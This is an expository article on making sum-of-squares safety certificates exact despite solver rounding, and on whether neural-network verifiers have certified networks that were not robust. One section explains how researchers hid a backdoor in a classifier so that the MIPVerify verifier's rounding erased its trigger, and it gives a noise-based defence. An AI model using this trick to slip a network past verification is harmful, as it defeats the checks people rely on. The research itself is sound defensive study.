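The last condition is stronger than necessary, since it would be enough for B to decrease on the states where B ≤ 0. In *Exact Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Sums-Of-Squares Representation*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2011) explain that they use the stronger condition because the weaker one multiplies one unknown polynomial by another, which makes the search much harder.

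Checking these inequalities does not require solving the equations of motion. For example, if x changes at the rate −x + y and y at the rate −y, then V = x² + y² gives −dV/dt = 2x² − 2xy + 2y². This equals x² + y² + (x − y)², a sum of squares, so V never increases. The check is the same whether V comes from a solver or from an AI model.

To look for such squares, a computer can search for a matrix. Let z be a vector of monomials, such as (x, y), and let Q be a symmetric matrix with p = z'Qz. Q is a *Gram matrix* of p if it is also *positive semidefinite*, meaning that v'Qv ≥ 0 for every vector v, or equivalently that Q has no negative eigenvalues. Such a Q proves that p is never negative, because setting v = z gives p = z'Qz ≥ 0 for all x and y. In the example, Q has rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2), and its eigenvalues are 1 and 3.

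The method relies on a theorem, stated in *Sums of Squares in Macaulay2* (Cifuentes, Kahle and Parrilo, 2018), that if z contains all monomials up to half the degree of p, then p is a sum of squares exactly when it has a Gram matrix. Matching the coefficients of p and z'Qz gives linear equations in the entries of Q. The unknown coefficients of V or B also enter these equations linearly, so one solver run can search for the function and its Gram matrices together. A problem with linear equations and positive semidefinite matrices is called a *semidefinite program*.

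Barrier conditions apply only on certain regions, and multipliers handle this much as they do in Farkas' lemma. If the starting states are those with θ(x) ≥ 0, the solver looks for sums of squares σ₀ and σ₁ with

−B = σ₀ + σ₁θ.

On the starting states every term on the right is nonnegative, so B ≤ 0 there.

The method is incomplete because some polynomials are never negative but aren't sums of squares. Hilbert showed that such polynomials exist in all but three cases: one variable, degree two, and two variables with degree four.

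### A polynomial with no slack

False proofs come from numerical errors in the matrix Q. A semidefinite solver returns a Q that satisfies the linear equations only approximately, and the smallest eigenvalue of Q may be slightly negative.

Take z = (1, x, x²). Then z'Qz is

q₁₁ + 2q₁₂x + (2q₁₃ + q₂₂)x² + 2q₂₃x³ + q₃₃x⁴.

The polynomial p = x⁴ − 2x² + 1 equals (x² − 1)², so it is never negative. Matching coefficients gives q₁₁ = q₃₃ = 1, q₁₂ = q₂₃ = 0 and 2q₁₃ + q₂₂ = −2. For Q to be positive semidefinite, q₂₂ must be at least 0 and q₁₃² at most q₁₁q₃₃ = 1. But q₁₃ = −1 − q₂₂/2, so q₁₃² exceeds 1 unless q₂₂ = 0. So p has only one positive semidefinite Gram matrix, with rows (1, 0, −1), (0, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 1). Its eigenvalues are 0, 0 and 2, so it is singular.

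If a solver returns q₂₂ = 10⁻⁹, we can adjust q₁₃ until the equation holds exactly, but then q₁₃² is slightly more than 1 and the matrix has a negative eigenvalue. If we remove the negative eigenvalue, the equation fails, because only the exact matrix satisfies the equation and has no negative eigenvalues.

Subtracting 10⁻⁹ from p gives a polynomial that is negative at x = 1, so no Gram matrix exists for it. The matrix above still satisfies all of the new polynomial's equations except the one for the constant term, which it misses by 10⁻⁹. Naceur, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Certified bounds on optimization problems in quantum theory*, ran the commercial solver MOSEK with tolerances of 10⁻⁸, and a solver with that setting may return this matrix as a solution. A user who accepted it as a proof would have a false certificate. A tolerance of 10⁻¹² would reject the matrix for p − 10⁻⁹ but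 allow the same error for p − 10⁻¹³.

An error of 10⁻⁹ sounds harmless, but tolerances can also shift a solver's answer by a large amount. Waki, Nakata and Muramatsu (2012) studied the problem of minimising x subject to x ≥ 0 and x² − 1 ≥ 0. The minimum is plainly 1. The sum-of-squares method looks for the largest c with

x − c = σ₀ + σ₁x + σ₂(x² − 1),

where σ₀, σ₁ and σ₂ are sums of squares. The highest powers on the right can't cancel, because each has a positive coefficient and the odd powers come only from σ₁x. Since the left side has degree 1, σ₀ and σ₁ must be constants and σ₂ must be zero. That leaves −c = σ₀ ≥ 0, so the best possible c is 0, however high a degree the user allows. Standard solvers nevertheless reported values approaching 1 as the degree rose. Their tolerances let them solve the problem for a slightly different polynomial. Here the reported bound happens to be true,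 but the certificate that supposedly proves it doesn't exist. A solver with many more digits, SDPA-GMP, handled the problem correctly.

Adding to p instead of subtracting gives a much easier case. For p + 0.1, the matrix with q₁₁ = 1.1, q₁₃ = q₃₁ = −1.02, q₂₂ = 0.04, q₃₃ = 1 and zeros elsewhere satisfies every equation. Its smallest eigenvalue is about 0.029, so small changes to its entries can't make any eigenvalue negative.

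### Rounding and projection

In 2008 Peyrl and Parrilo published a procedure that uses this slack. It first rounds the solver's matrix to simple fractions. Rounding usually breaks the linear equations, so the procedure then uses exact fractions to compute the nearest matrix that satisfies them. Finally, it checks that this matrix is positive semidefinite.

Suppose a solver returns q₁₃ = −1.0173 and q₂₂ = 0.0346 for p + 0.1, with the other entries as before. Rounding to two decimals gives −1.02 and 0.03. Now 2q₁₃ + q₂₂ is −2.01 instead of −2, an error of 0.01. Three entries of the matrix contribute to this coefficient, namely q₁₃, its mirror image q₃₁, and q₂₂, so the nearest correction adds a third of 0.01 to each. The result is q₁₃ = −61/60 and q₂₂ = 1/30, and the matrix is positive definite, meaning that all its eigenvalues are positive. Reading off the squares gives

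x⁴ − 2x² + 1.1 = (x² − 61/60)² + x²/30 + 239/3600.

Anyone can check this by multiplying it out.

Cifuentes and colleagues give a condition under which the procedure must succeed. Let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of the solver's matrix, and let δ be the distance from that matrix to the set of matrices that satisfy the equations exactly. (The distance between two matrices is the square root of the sum of the squared differences of their entries.) If λ > δ, any rounding that moves the matrix by less than

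√(λ² − δ²)

leads to a valid certificate. The reason is Pythagoras' theorem. Getting from the solver's matrix to the final one takes a step of length δ onto the exact set and a step within that set, at right angles to the first, which is no longer than the rounding distance. The total is therefore less than λ, and a change smaller than λ can't make an eigenvalue negative. In the example, λ is about 0.031, δ is zero, and the rounding moved the matrix by 0.006.

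The procedure is sound because the last check is exact. That check will correctly fail for p − 10⁻⁹. Users still need to read the output carefully, because the software package that Cifuentes and colleagues describe returns the floating-point matrix when the rounding fails.

Lin and colleagues applied a version of this to *hybrid systems*, which combine continuous motion with sudden switches between modes. They first round the barrier function. The rounded function doesn't have to be close to the solver's, as long as it still satisfies the inequalities. They then fix that function, solve again for the remaining Gram matrices, refine them, and recover exact ones.

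In one of their examples, x changes at the rate −5.5y + y² and y at the rate 6x − x², within the square where both lie between 1 and 5. The system starts with x between 4 and 4.5 and y = 1, and must never reach the region where x is between 1 and 2 and y is between 2 and 3. The solver returned a polynomial of degree four, whose x⁴ and y⁴ terms had coefficients of about 10⁻⁶. Rounding to fractions with denominators of at most 1000 removed those terms and left a cubic, and exact sums of squares then proved that the cubic meets every condition. At the corner (4, 1) of the starting region, the cubic is on the correct side of zero by 24/950, or about 0.025. That margin is small, since any change to the coefficient of x³ changes the cubic's value there by 64 times as much.

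A second example, a predator–prey model with two modes, needed one function per mode and an extra condition that the new mode's function has the right sign after every switch. The method produced exact functions there too. It can fail even when a suitable function exists, because the user has to choose the degrees and the largest denominator in advance.

### When no positive definite matrix exists

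The success condition is useless when λ can't be positive. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2013) note in *Certification of Bounds of Non-linear Functions* that rounding and projection fail if no positive definite matrix satisfies the semidefinite program's equations, that is, if the program isn't *strictly feasible*. The only Gram matrix of (x² − 1)² was singular, and every positive semidefinite Gram matrix is singular when its polynomial touches zero. If p is zero at some point, then z'Qz is zero there, and a positive semidefinite Q must send that z to zero. For (x² − 1)², the points 1 and −1 give the vectors (1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1), and Q sends both to zero.

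Singular Gram matrices come up often in safety proofs. Every Lyapunov function is zero at the system's resting point, so if z includes the constant monomial 1, all of the function's Gram matrices are singular. The best possible bound is also the hardest to make exact, because the solver raises the bound until the matrix is singular and any further increase would make it lose positivity.

*Facial reduction* removes the directions in which Q has to be zero. For the Lyapunov function, we leave 1 out of z. For (x² − 1)², we replace the three monomials with the single polynomial x² − 1, and the Gram matrix becomes the number 1, which is positive. These directions have to be exact, but the solver only approximates them. Davis and Papp (2021), in *Dual Certificates and Efficient Rational Sum-of-Squares Decompositions for Polynomial Optimization*, also point out that a polynomial with rational coefficients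 can be a sum of squares without being a sum of squares of polynomials with rational coefficients, though only if it has no slack. An exact certificate may then need numbers such as √2, which make checking slower.

Often the easiest solution is to prove a slightly weaker statement. A recent result in pure mathematics shows how small a weakening can be enough. De Klerk and Laurent had conjectured that, for even n, the smallest constant C for which x₁x₂⋯xₙ + C has a sum-of-squares certificate of degree n on the cube [0, 1]ⁿ is 1/(n(n + 2)). Solver results agreed with this for n = 2, 4 and 6. For n = 8 the formula gives 1/80, or 0.0125, but *Sum-of-squares certificates for symmetric polynomials on the hypercube* (Polak, 2026) reports a numerical value of about 0.0107.

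That was only evidence, so Polak fixed C at 0.011, slightly worse than the numerical optimum, and searched for Gram matrices whose smallest eigenvalue was as large as possible. That eigenvalue was about 10⁻¹². A solver with a tolerance of 10⁻⁸ would have been far too coarse, but Polak used SDPA-GMP, which computes with higher precision. After rounding, he corrected the 155 unknown entries to satisfy all 67 equations exactly, then confirmed that the matrices were positive by computing determinants with exact fractions. The certificate disproves the conjectured value for n = 8.

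### Paying for the errors with a constant

Polak left some slack and then recovered an exact certificate. *Perturbation and compensation* makes this systematic. Before running the solver, we set aside a small sum of squares, such as 0.01(1 + x² + x⁴), and ask for a certificate of what remains. The squares we set aside then absorb the residual. If the residual is 10⁻⁸x, for example, they can absorb it because 0.01 + 10⁻⁸x + 0.01x² is always positive.

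We can also compensate afterwards, by weakening the claim. Henrion, Ibrahim and Magron (2026), in *Exact certification for conic optimization over quadratic modules*, give a small example, the claim that x ≥ −1 on the interval from −1 to 1. An exact certificate is

x + 1 = ½(1 + x)² + ½(1 − x²),

where the last term is nonnegative on the interval. Suppose rounding changes the second ½ to 0.4999. The first term then has to become 0.5001 + x + 0.4999x², which isn't a sum of squares, because its Gram matrix has determinant −10⁻⁸. To repair it, they use the identity 1 = ½(1 + x²) + ½(1 − x²). Adding 2 × 10⁻⁸ times this identity makes the determinant positive, and the result is an exact proof that x ≥ −1 − 2 × 10⁻⁸.

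The correction grows with the size of the problem. On a box, the repair multiplies the size of the mismatch by the number of monomials in z, which is 286 for ten variables and monomials up to degree three. Henrion and colleagues show that on a ball the factor is only the degree plus one, or 4 in this case. Whether their repair works also depends on how the user describes the region. It works if a box is given by inequalities like 1 − x² ≥ 0, but not if it is given only by 1 − x ≥ 0 and 1 + x ≥ 0, although both describe the same points.

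For a single lower bound, the user can accept a slightly lower number. A barrier function has several inequalities that share one unknown B, and adding a constant to B to satisfy one may make another harder to satisfy. Suppose the repaired proof shows only that B ≤ 10⁻⁶ on the starting states. Subtracting 10⁻⁶ from B fixes that condition and leaves dB/dt unchanged, but it also lowers B on the unsafe states. If B was at least 0.001 there, it stays positive and the proof still holds. Henrion and colleagues handle the general problem by looking for a change to the unknown polynomial that loosens all the inequalities at once, and they calculate the smallest loss this can cause. Their method works only if such a change exists, but it doesn't require the solver to return a positive definite matrix.

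Naceur and colleagues tested compensation on a problem in quantum physics with a known answer. The CHSH expression adds up correlations between measurements by two separated parties, and quantum theory limits it to 2√2, or about 2.828427124746. MOSEK returned an upper bound of 2.828427122879, which is false because the true maximum is higher. The error is smaller than the tolerance, so the solver was working as designed. Rounding, projection and a compensating constant then gave an exact proof of the bound 2.828427125402, which is less than 10⁻⁹ above the true maximum.

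They also found that splitting a large Gram matrix into several small ones sometimes gives a better bound after certification. Before certification, the split generally gives a weaker bound because it restricts the squares that the solver can use, but small matrices also need smaller repairs.

### Polynomial bounds checked in Coq

In *Formal Proofs for Nonlinear Optimization*, Magron, Allamigeon and colleagues (2014) used compensation in Coq, a proof assistant now called Rocq, whose kernel checks each proof. They read the solver's floating-point numbers as fractions, subtracted the resulting squares from the polynomial, and bounded the remainder, rather than trying to recover an exact sum of squares.

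Rescaling the variables to lie between 0 and 1 keeps every monomial between 0 and 1 as well, so the leftover polynomial is at least the sum of its negative coefficients. If a solver returns (x² − 1.0000001)² for our polynomial (x² − 1)², the leftover is about 2 × 10⁻⁷x² − 2 × 10⁻⁷. This proves that (x² − 1)² ≥ −2.1 × 10⁻⁷ on the interval from 0 to 1, even though the polynomial has no slack, but it doesn't prove that the polynomial is nonnegative.

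As with linear programs, this works only if the variables have limits, which rules out a Lyapunov function for the whole plane.

Magron and colleagues wanted to check inequalities from Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest packing of equal spheres. Formally checking all the nonlinear inequalities in that proof took about 5,000 hours of processor time with the method then in use. For one of the proof's six-variable polynomials, their program found the certificate in 0.04 seconds and Coq checked it in 0.16 seconds. Micromega, an existing Coq procedure that recovers an exact certificate, took 18 seconds. For a harder six-variable polynomial, the new program took 4.8 seconds to search and 26.4 seconds to check, while micromega failed to finish within an hour even with all but three of the variables fixed. The new program was faster partly because it solved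 a smaller semidefinite program, so the difference in times doesn't measure how long exact recovery takes by itself.

Checking a proof can still take longer than finding it. Magron and colleagues needed about 200 seconds to verify bounds on one function with a division and a square root, and Coq spent about 90% of that time comparing polynomials.

### Certificates that tolerate errors

An ordinary sum-of-squares certificate rewrites the polynomial, so any error makes it a certificate for a different polynomial. Davis and Papp avoid this with *dual certificates*, which are separate lists of numbers. For z = (1, x, x²), the list is y = (y₀, …, y₄), which defines a matrix Λ(y) with rows (y₀, y₁, y₂), (y₁, y₂, y₃) and (y₂, y₃, y₄).

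To certify a polynomial s, we look for a second list v such that

S = Λ(y)⁻¹ Λ(v) Λ(y)⁻¹

satisfies z'Sz = s. For a fixed y these are linear equations in v, so we can solve them exactly in fractions. If Λ(y) is positive definite and Λ(v) is positive semidefinite, S is positive semidefinite too and is a Gram matrix of s.

The solver supplies only y, which doesn't have to be accurate. A different y leads to a different S, but the equation z'Sz = s still holds exactly because we chose v to make it hold. The approximate inverse R in Rump's test for non-singular matrices worked in the same way. Davis and Papp show that every polynomial with slack has a whole region of dual certificates, so a numerical method can easily find one, and the exact squares then follow without rounding or projection. In some of their test problems, the best bound they could certify was indistinguishable from the true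 minimum in double precision. The method still can't certify polynomials without slack.

All these methods use long fractions at some point, which can be slow for large matrices. A *verified positive-definiteness test* needs only floating-point arithmetic with controlled rounding. It proves that an exact Gram matrix exists near the solver's matrix without constructing it. Suppose z has N monomials and every coefficient of z'Qz is within r of the correct one. We could correct Q by changing each entry by at most r, which would lower its eigenvalues by at most Nr. So if the smallest eigenvalue of Q is at least Nr, an exact Gram matrix exists. For p + 0.1 with r = 10⁻⁸, the test compares 0.029 with 3 × 10⁻⁸ and passes easily. For p − 10⁻⁹ it fails, because the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix we used there is zero.

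Both numbers need rigorous bounds. Interval arithmetic bounds r. For the eigenvalue, Rump published a test based on Cholesky factorisation, a standard way to write a positive definite matrix as LL'. The test subtracts a constant from the diagonal that is large enough to cover all rounding errors in the factorisation. If the reduced matrix can still be factorised in floating point, the original matrix is positive definite.

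Roux, Voronin and Sankaranarayanan (2016) used tests of this kind to check polynomial *invariants*, which are regions that a program or physical system can't leave once inside. Some invariants published by other researchers failed. A failed test means that the published numbers didn't prove the claim, but the invariant may still be valid, since the matrix may just have too little slack. Their remedy is *padding*, which means requiring from the start that all the matrix's eigenvalues exceed a small positive number, so that the solver's errors are less likely to use up the margin. If the padded problem has no solution, the user has to try a different invariant or go back to facial reduction.

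## Have neural-network verifiers certified networks that were not robust?

Yes, researchers have made several verifiers certify a network as robust and then produced an input that disproved the claim. In the best-documented cases, they deliberately exploited rounding. Accidental cases are harder to count because a false certificate is discovered only if someone finds a counterexample.

### Local robustness and two kinds of verifier

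An image classifier gives every possible label a score and picks the label with the highest one. Suppose it gives a picture x₀ the label t. For any picture x, let the *margin* be the score of t minus the highest other score:

L(x) = y_t − max{y_i : i ≠ t}.

The network is *locally robust* at x₀ if L(x) > 0 for every picture x whose pixels all lie between 0 and 1 and differ from those of x₀ by at most ε. Jia and Rinard (2020) use this definition in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*.

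One kind of verifier, called complete, searches every case. MIPVerify, for example, describes the network as a mixed-integer program and uses a solver such as Gurobi to find the smallest margin. If the margin is above zero, MIPVerify reports that the network is robust. Rounding errors can occur when MIPVerify computes the limits for each ReLU, when the solver discards branches, and in the final comparison with zero. Other complete verifiers use *SMT solvers*, which combine logical case-splitting with arithmetic. These could compute exactly in principle, but Jia and Rinard found that those used for neural networks all relied on floating point for speed.

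The other kind, *bound propagation*, encloses each ReLU between straight lines. If the input z lies between −1 and 1, the output is at least 0 and at most (z + 1)/2. The verifier carries such bounds through the network to get a lower bound on the margin. Every multiplication and addition is rounded, often to single precision on a graphics processor (GPU). The lines allow outputs that the ReLU cannot produce, up to 0.5 too high in this example, and this slack is usually much larger than the rounding errors. The slack also makes the method incomplete, so the leading verifiers add branch and bound, splitting on the inputs or on whether a ReLU is on or off. Splitting tightens the bounds, which reduces the slack that outweighed the rounding errors.

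### Certificates at the edge

Jia and Rinard trained small, ordinary networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs. They took 32 certified pictures from each set and dimmed each one to within a ten-millionth of the point where MIPVerify would stop certifying it. They then used MIPVerify to find the allowed picture with the smallest margin, and randomly changed its pixels by up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ while staying within the allowed range.

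They tried this against five programs for running the network, two on ordinary processors and three on GPUs. In 82 of the 320 combinations of picture and program, 16 on MNIST and 66 on CIFAR10, the program mislabelled a picture even though MIPVerify had ruled this out. In 18 cases the nudging wasn't necessary. The program with the most failures, 32 of the 82, used the Winograd algorithm, a fast way to compute convolutions that makes larger rounding errors. At least half of the 64 pictures therefore had a certificate that was false for some program.

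These failures show that a certificate from MIPVerify was unreliable near the boundary, even for a network that nobody had tampered with. Either the solver's rounding or the network's could have caused them, since both can push a tiny margin below zero.

CROWN, a bound-propagation verifier without branch and bound, did better on the same pictures. It certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST pictures but none of the dimmed ones, because its slack was larger than the remaining margins. Jia and Rinard had to design a network specifically to get a false certificate from CROWN. Verifiers often merge consecutive layers when the ReLUs between them are always on, which gives the same function in real numbers but rounds differently. CROWN certified robustness on the designed network, but all five programs had counterexamples.

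Jia and Rinard reject the fix of verifying a network for ε = 0.1 and claiming robustness only for 0.09999, because nobody has shown how large the error can get, and a network's designer can make it larger by scaling the scores. An exact solver wouldn't be enough either, because the ReLU limits and the network's own output would also have to be computed exactly.

### A backdoor that the solver rounded away

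Someone who supplies the network can do much more damage than pushing an image across a decision boundary. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) describes how a second behaviour was hidden in a network without MIPVerify detecting it.

The cause is the order of the additions, as with 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³. One unit of their network adds two huge numbers of opposite sign and a small number that acts as a switch. The program that runs the network adds them in an order that preserves the small number. The solver inside MIPVerify does its arithmetic in an order that the user can't easily control, and it rounds the small number away, so it analyses a network whose switch can never change. Zombori and colleagues tested thousands of variants of a small network of this kind with Gurobi, CPLEX and the open-source solver GLPK, and all three gave the wrong answer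 every time.

They then added such a switch to an MNIST classifier that its makers had trained to resist changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. A change well within that limit made the network mislabel a picture. MIPVerify reported that 4.38% of the test pictures were vulnerable, exactly as for the original classifier, but in fact all of them were. Two ordinary attack programs, which search for misclassified inputs, found counterexamples for more than 30% and more than 90% of the pictures, exposing failures that a supposedly complete verifier had missed. But a slightly more elaborate trigger hid the backdoor from both programs too.

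The proposed defence is to change every weight at random by about one part in a billion before verifying. This barely affects an ordinary network. The original classifier kept its accuracy of 98.11%, and MIPVerify gave the same verdict as before on every test picture. In the tampered network, though, a billionth of a huge weight is still millions of times larger than the switch signal, so the two huge numbers no longer cancel and the switch stops depending on rounding.

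In about half of the random draws, the backdoor is permanently off. In the other half it still works, but the solver can now detect it, and at this noise level MIPVerify did so on 98.3% of the test pictures. A clean result after one draw is therefore weak evidence about the original network. Ten independent draws would reduce the chance of missing this backdoor to roughly one in a thousand. The certifier could also approve the altered network instead of the original. Zombori and colleagues offer the defence only against their own attack and expect that other attacks are possible.

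Quick tests of other verifiers suggest that the weakness is common. On the network with the backdoor, nnenum wrongly certified 180 of 980 pictures and answered "unknown" for the rest. Neurify certified all 1,000 that it processed, but its bounds included infinities and invalid numbers, so an ordinary bug may have been responsible.

### Errors without an adversary

The best evidence about accidental errors comes from VNN-COMP, an annual contest in which verifiers attempt the same few thousand problems. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if its guesses are right more than 15 times in 16. The organisers usually don't know the true answer. If two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation has to supply a valid counterexample.

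The error counts below cover the main track and come from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The 2025 organisers scored the same runs twice, first accepting only exact counterexamples and then also accepting those that missed by up to 10⁻⁶.

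| Tool | 2025, exact | 2025, within 10⁻⁶ | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN (winner in both years) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| Act | – | – | 10 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 14 |
| Agate | – | – | 955 |
| Vibecheck, Bright, n2v | – | – | 0 |

These counts include false proofs, but also invalid or missing counterexamples, which are false alarms or clerical failures. The problems with Agate and SobolBox were unrelated to rounding. Agate's developer blames a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples, and that bug probably explains most of the 955. SobolBox samples the network's outputs and reports a proof if the samples look safe, and its author describes those verdicts as unsound.

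The remaining errors are harder to classify. Act made three on ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks. Other tools settled all 186 of those problems, and Act correctly found all but one of the violations, so at most one of its three errors can be a false proof. NeuralSAT made 86 of its 94 errors on one sentence-classification benchmark. The two reports list the same version of NeuralSAT's code, so the stricter rules for counterexamples in 2026 may explain the increase in errors better than a new fault.

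*The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) reports in a footnote that the verifier Marabou was unsound on a set of vision transformers, because Gurobi could return "infeasible" where counterexamples should exist. A rival team had noticed the problem, and the Marabou team was still investigating the cause, which could have been rounding, a tolerance, or a mistake in how Marabou described the network to Gurobi.

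### Tests with known answers

The contest can miss false proofs. In 2026, the tenth-placed tool, Act, certified all 200 of the vision-transformer problems, while the winner certified 123. Nobody produced a counterexample, so Act got full marks. Act may handle these networks unusually well, or some of its proofs may be wrong, and we can't tell which from the scores. The benchmark's proposers had removed most problems with findable counterexamples, and they warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. In the long term, the organisers want to require tools to supply a checkable proof whenever they certify a problem.

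Until then, testers can use problems with known answers. The SAT ReLU benchmark turns 100 logic puzzles into networks, and half of the puzzles have a solution. A solution counts only if every input is exactly 0 or 1, so a tool that returns 0.9999999 fails. The benchmark therefore strictly tests rounding as well as logic. In 2026, SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier, made all 14 of its errors on this benchmark, and CORA made its only error there.

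In *SoundnessBench* (2024), Zhou and colleagues instead planted 206 counterexamples in 26 networks. Most verifiers run a quick attack before they attempt a proof, so if a counterexample is easy to find, the proof code never runs. Zhou and colleagues made theirs very hard for an attack to find by training the networks to be wrong at chosen points and robust almost everywhere else.

The 2026 contest included 60 problems of this type, and the property to be proved appears to be true in 14 of them. α,β-CROWN proved those 14, found 45 counterexamples and made one error. That was its only error in the main track, and it occurred on a benchmark that its own team had proposed. NeuralSAT made eight errors. The other five tools with results made none, mostly because they left many problems unanswered.

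### Are natural margins large enough?

Developers have a reasonable case for using floating point. Trained networks tolerate small changes to their weights, which is why people can run them in low precision, and an error in the sixteenth digit won't change a verdict that has a comfortable margin. Zombori and colleagues' experiment supports this, since changing every weight by a billionth changed none of the verdicts on the original classifier. Jia and Rinard had to dim their pictures to make the margin small enough for rounding errors to matter. In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 problems with one error, while Vibecheck, which its developers wrote with an AI coding tool, solved 3,108 with none.

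The double scoring in 2025 weakens the claim about margins. The organisers scored the results twice because some counterexamples worked on one machine and failed on another. Allowing an error of 10⁻⁶ raised the total number of incorrect results from 62 to 495. Each tool lost exactly as many accepted proofs as it gained errors, so all 433 extra errors were claimed proofs. SobolBox accounts for 382 of them. The other 51 came from NNV, CORA, NeuralSAT and PyRAT, and make up about 1.2% of the proofs that those four tools had been credited with. In each of the 51 cases, the property was either false or held by no more than about a millionth.

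The rule changed again in 2026. A counterexample's input must now satisfy the specification exactly. If its output misses by up to 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample no longer counts against another tool's proof. This is fairer to the tools, since a loosened specification is a different problem, but it makes the 2026 figures less informative about near misses.

The error rates are also low because the tests were easy. A false proof is possible only when the property is false, and on most such problems a quick attack finds a counterexample first. The 2026 contest tested the proof code directly with hidden counterexamples, but it had only about 46 of them. Margins also depend on what people ask the verifier to prove. Searching for the largest ε it will certify leads toward the boundary of robustness, which Jia and Rinard approached on purpose.

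So the developers are probably right about ordinary networks and questions whose answers hold by a wide margin, but their argument doesn't apply when the network comes from someone who wants it to pass.

### Verifiers that round outward

A verifier can guard against rounding errors by computing its bounds in interval arithmetic. In 2⁶⁰ + 1 − 2⁶⁰, for example, the first sum rounds down to 2⁶⁰ and up to 2⁶⁰ + 256, because neighbouring doubles there are 256 apart. Subtracting 2⁶⁰ leaves an interval from 0 to 256. This is a loose bound on the true value of 1, but the verifier can no longer conclude that the switch is stuck at zero, so it has to keep searching or return "unknown".

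ReluVal, which computes with intervals, couldn't process Zombori and colleagues' larger network, the one with the backdoor, but it found the counterexample in every version of their small network that they tried. They still didn't consider its code fully reliable, because it widens its intervals by a fixed constant. A constant large enough to cover rounding error near 1 is far too small near 2⁶⁰. ReluVal also treats some coefficients in its formulas as exact when they are not.

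Every part of a verifier needs to allow for floating-point error. DeepPoly's developers designed its bounds to do so, but RefinePoly, a more powerful version, combines those bounds with a mixed-integer solver. RefinePoly wrongly certified 33 of 980 pictures on the network with the backdoor. Zombori and colleagues didn't trace the cause, but it may well be the added solver.

Outward rounding loosens the bounds, adds work to every operation, and can rule out the fastest hardware. In 2025, PyRAT's developers said that it maintained floating-point soundness, and they entered it on a machine without a GPU. It solved 2,092 problems, while α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 on a GPU machine of equal cost. The two tools also use different algorithms, so rounding explains only part of that gap, perhaps a small part. In 2026 the developers moved PyRAT to a GPU machine, and they now claim floating-point soundness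 only "on CPU". PyRAT had no recorded errors in the main track that year, but the developers' claim of soundness excludes any proof it computed on the GPU.

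## Does a proof about real numbers cover the network that actually runs?

A proof about a network's real-number model does not always cover the deployed network, whose output differs slightly from the model's. The size of the difference depends on the hardware, the software and sometimes how busy the server is. A property proved for the model can fail for the deployed network if the model satisfies it by a margin smaller than this difference, or if someone has designed the network to make the difference large.

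### Why the same network gives different outputs

Each unit of a network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the products, often thousands of them. As with 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, the order of the additions affects the result. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives the example of adding 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2. In single precision, adding them from left to right gives the stored value of 0.2. Adding 0.1 and 0.2 first, then subtracting 0.1, gives the next single-precision number up, about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ larger. In bfloat16, the two orders give 0.2002 and 0.2012, which differ by half a percent.

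The people who train a network rarely choose the order of its additions. Intel, Nvidia and Apple each supply their own library for this arithmetic, and BIFOLD's *Even the smallest number can make a big difference* describes research by Konrad Rieck's team on the security risks of the small differences between these libraries. A GPU splits long sums among many processors. In one common method, described in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), it adds the partial sums in whatever order the processors finish, so the order can vary between runs.

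A language model's output can also vary with the other requests its server is handling. Servers process several requests together in a *batch*, and GPU software splits its sums differently for different batch sizes. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the resulting differences pass from layer to layer and can eventually change the words the model produces. The calculation may be repeatable for any given batch, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out, but users can't control which batch their request joins. Mixture-of-experts models send each piece of text through only some parts of the network, and the choice of parts can also depend on the other requests in the batch, according to *DiFR* (2025). The output can then change by much more than a rounding error.

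### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász and colleagues distinguish two verification problems. The theoretical problem is to determine whether a safety property holds for the exact real-number function. The deployed problem is to determine whether it holds for the output that the network actually computes in its environment. That environment includes the precision and the order of operations, and it may vary randomly. A verifier is *theoretically sound* if its bounds contain the exact output, even though it calculates them in floating point. It is *practically sound* if its bounds contain every output that the deployed network can produce.

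Interval arithmetic makes a verifier theoretically sound. It also covers the deployed network if both use the same precision and perform operations in the same order. Suppose the verifier has shown that two numbers computed by the network are at least a and c. Their exact sum is then at least a + c. The verifier rounds a + c down, while the network rounds its sum to the nearest floating-point number. Since rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, the network's result can't fall below the verifier's bound. The same argument works for upper bounds and for every later step, but only if the verifier and the network calculate the same partial sums.

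*On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks* (Szász, 2025) shows how double-precision arithmetic can differ from exact arithmetic, using the sum of 2⁵³, 1 and 1, which is exactly 2⁵³ + 2.

| Order | Computed result | Interval bounds |
|---|---|---|
| (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 | 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 4 |
| (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ + 2 | 2⁵³ + 2 to 2⁵³ + 2 |

A verifier that adds the two ones first gets the exact answer with no uncertainty. But a network that starts from 2⁵³ loses each 1 to rounding and outputs 2⁵³, which is outside the verifier's bounds. Running the network in lower precision causes the same problem even if the order matches. In single precision, numbers just above 2⁵³ are about a billion apart, so both orders give 2⁵³.

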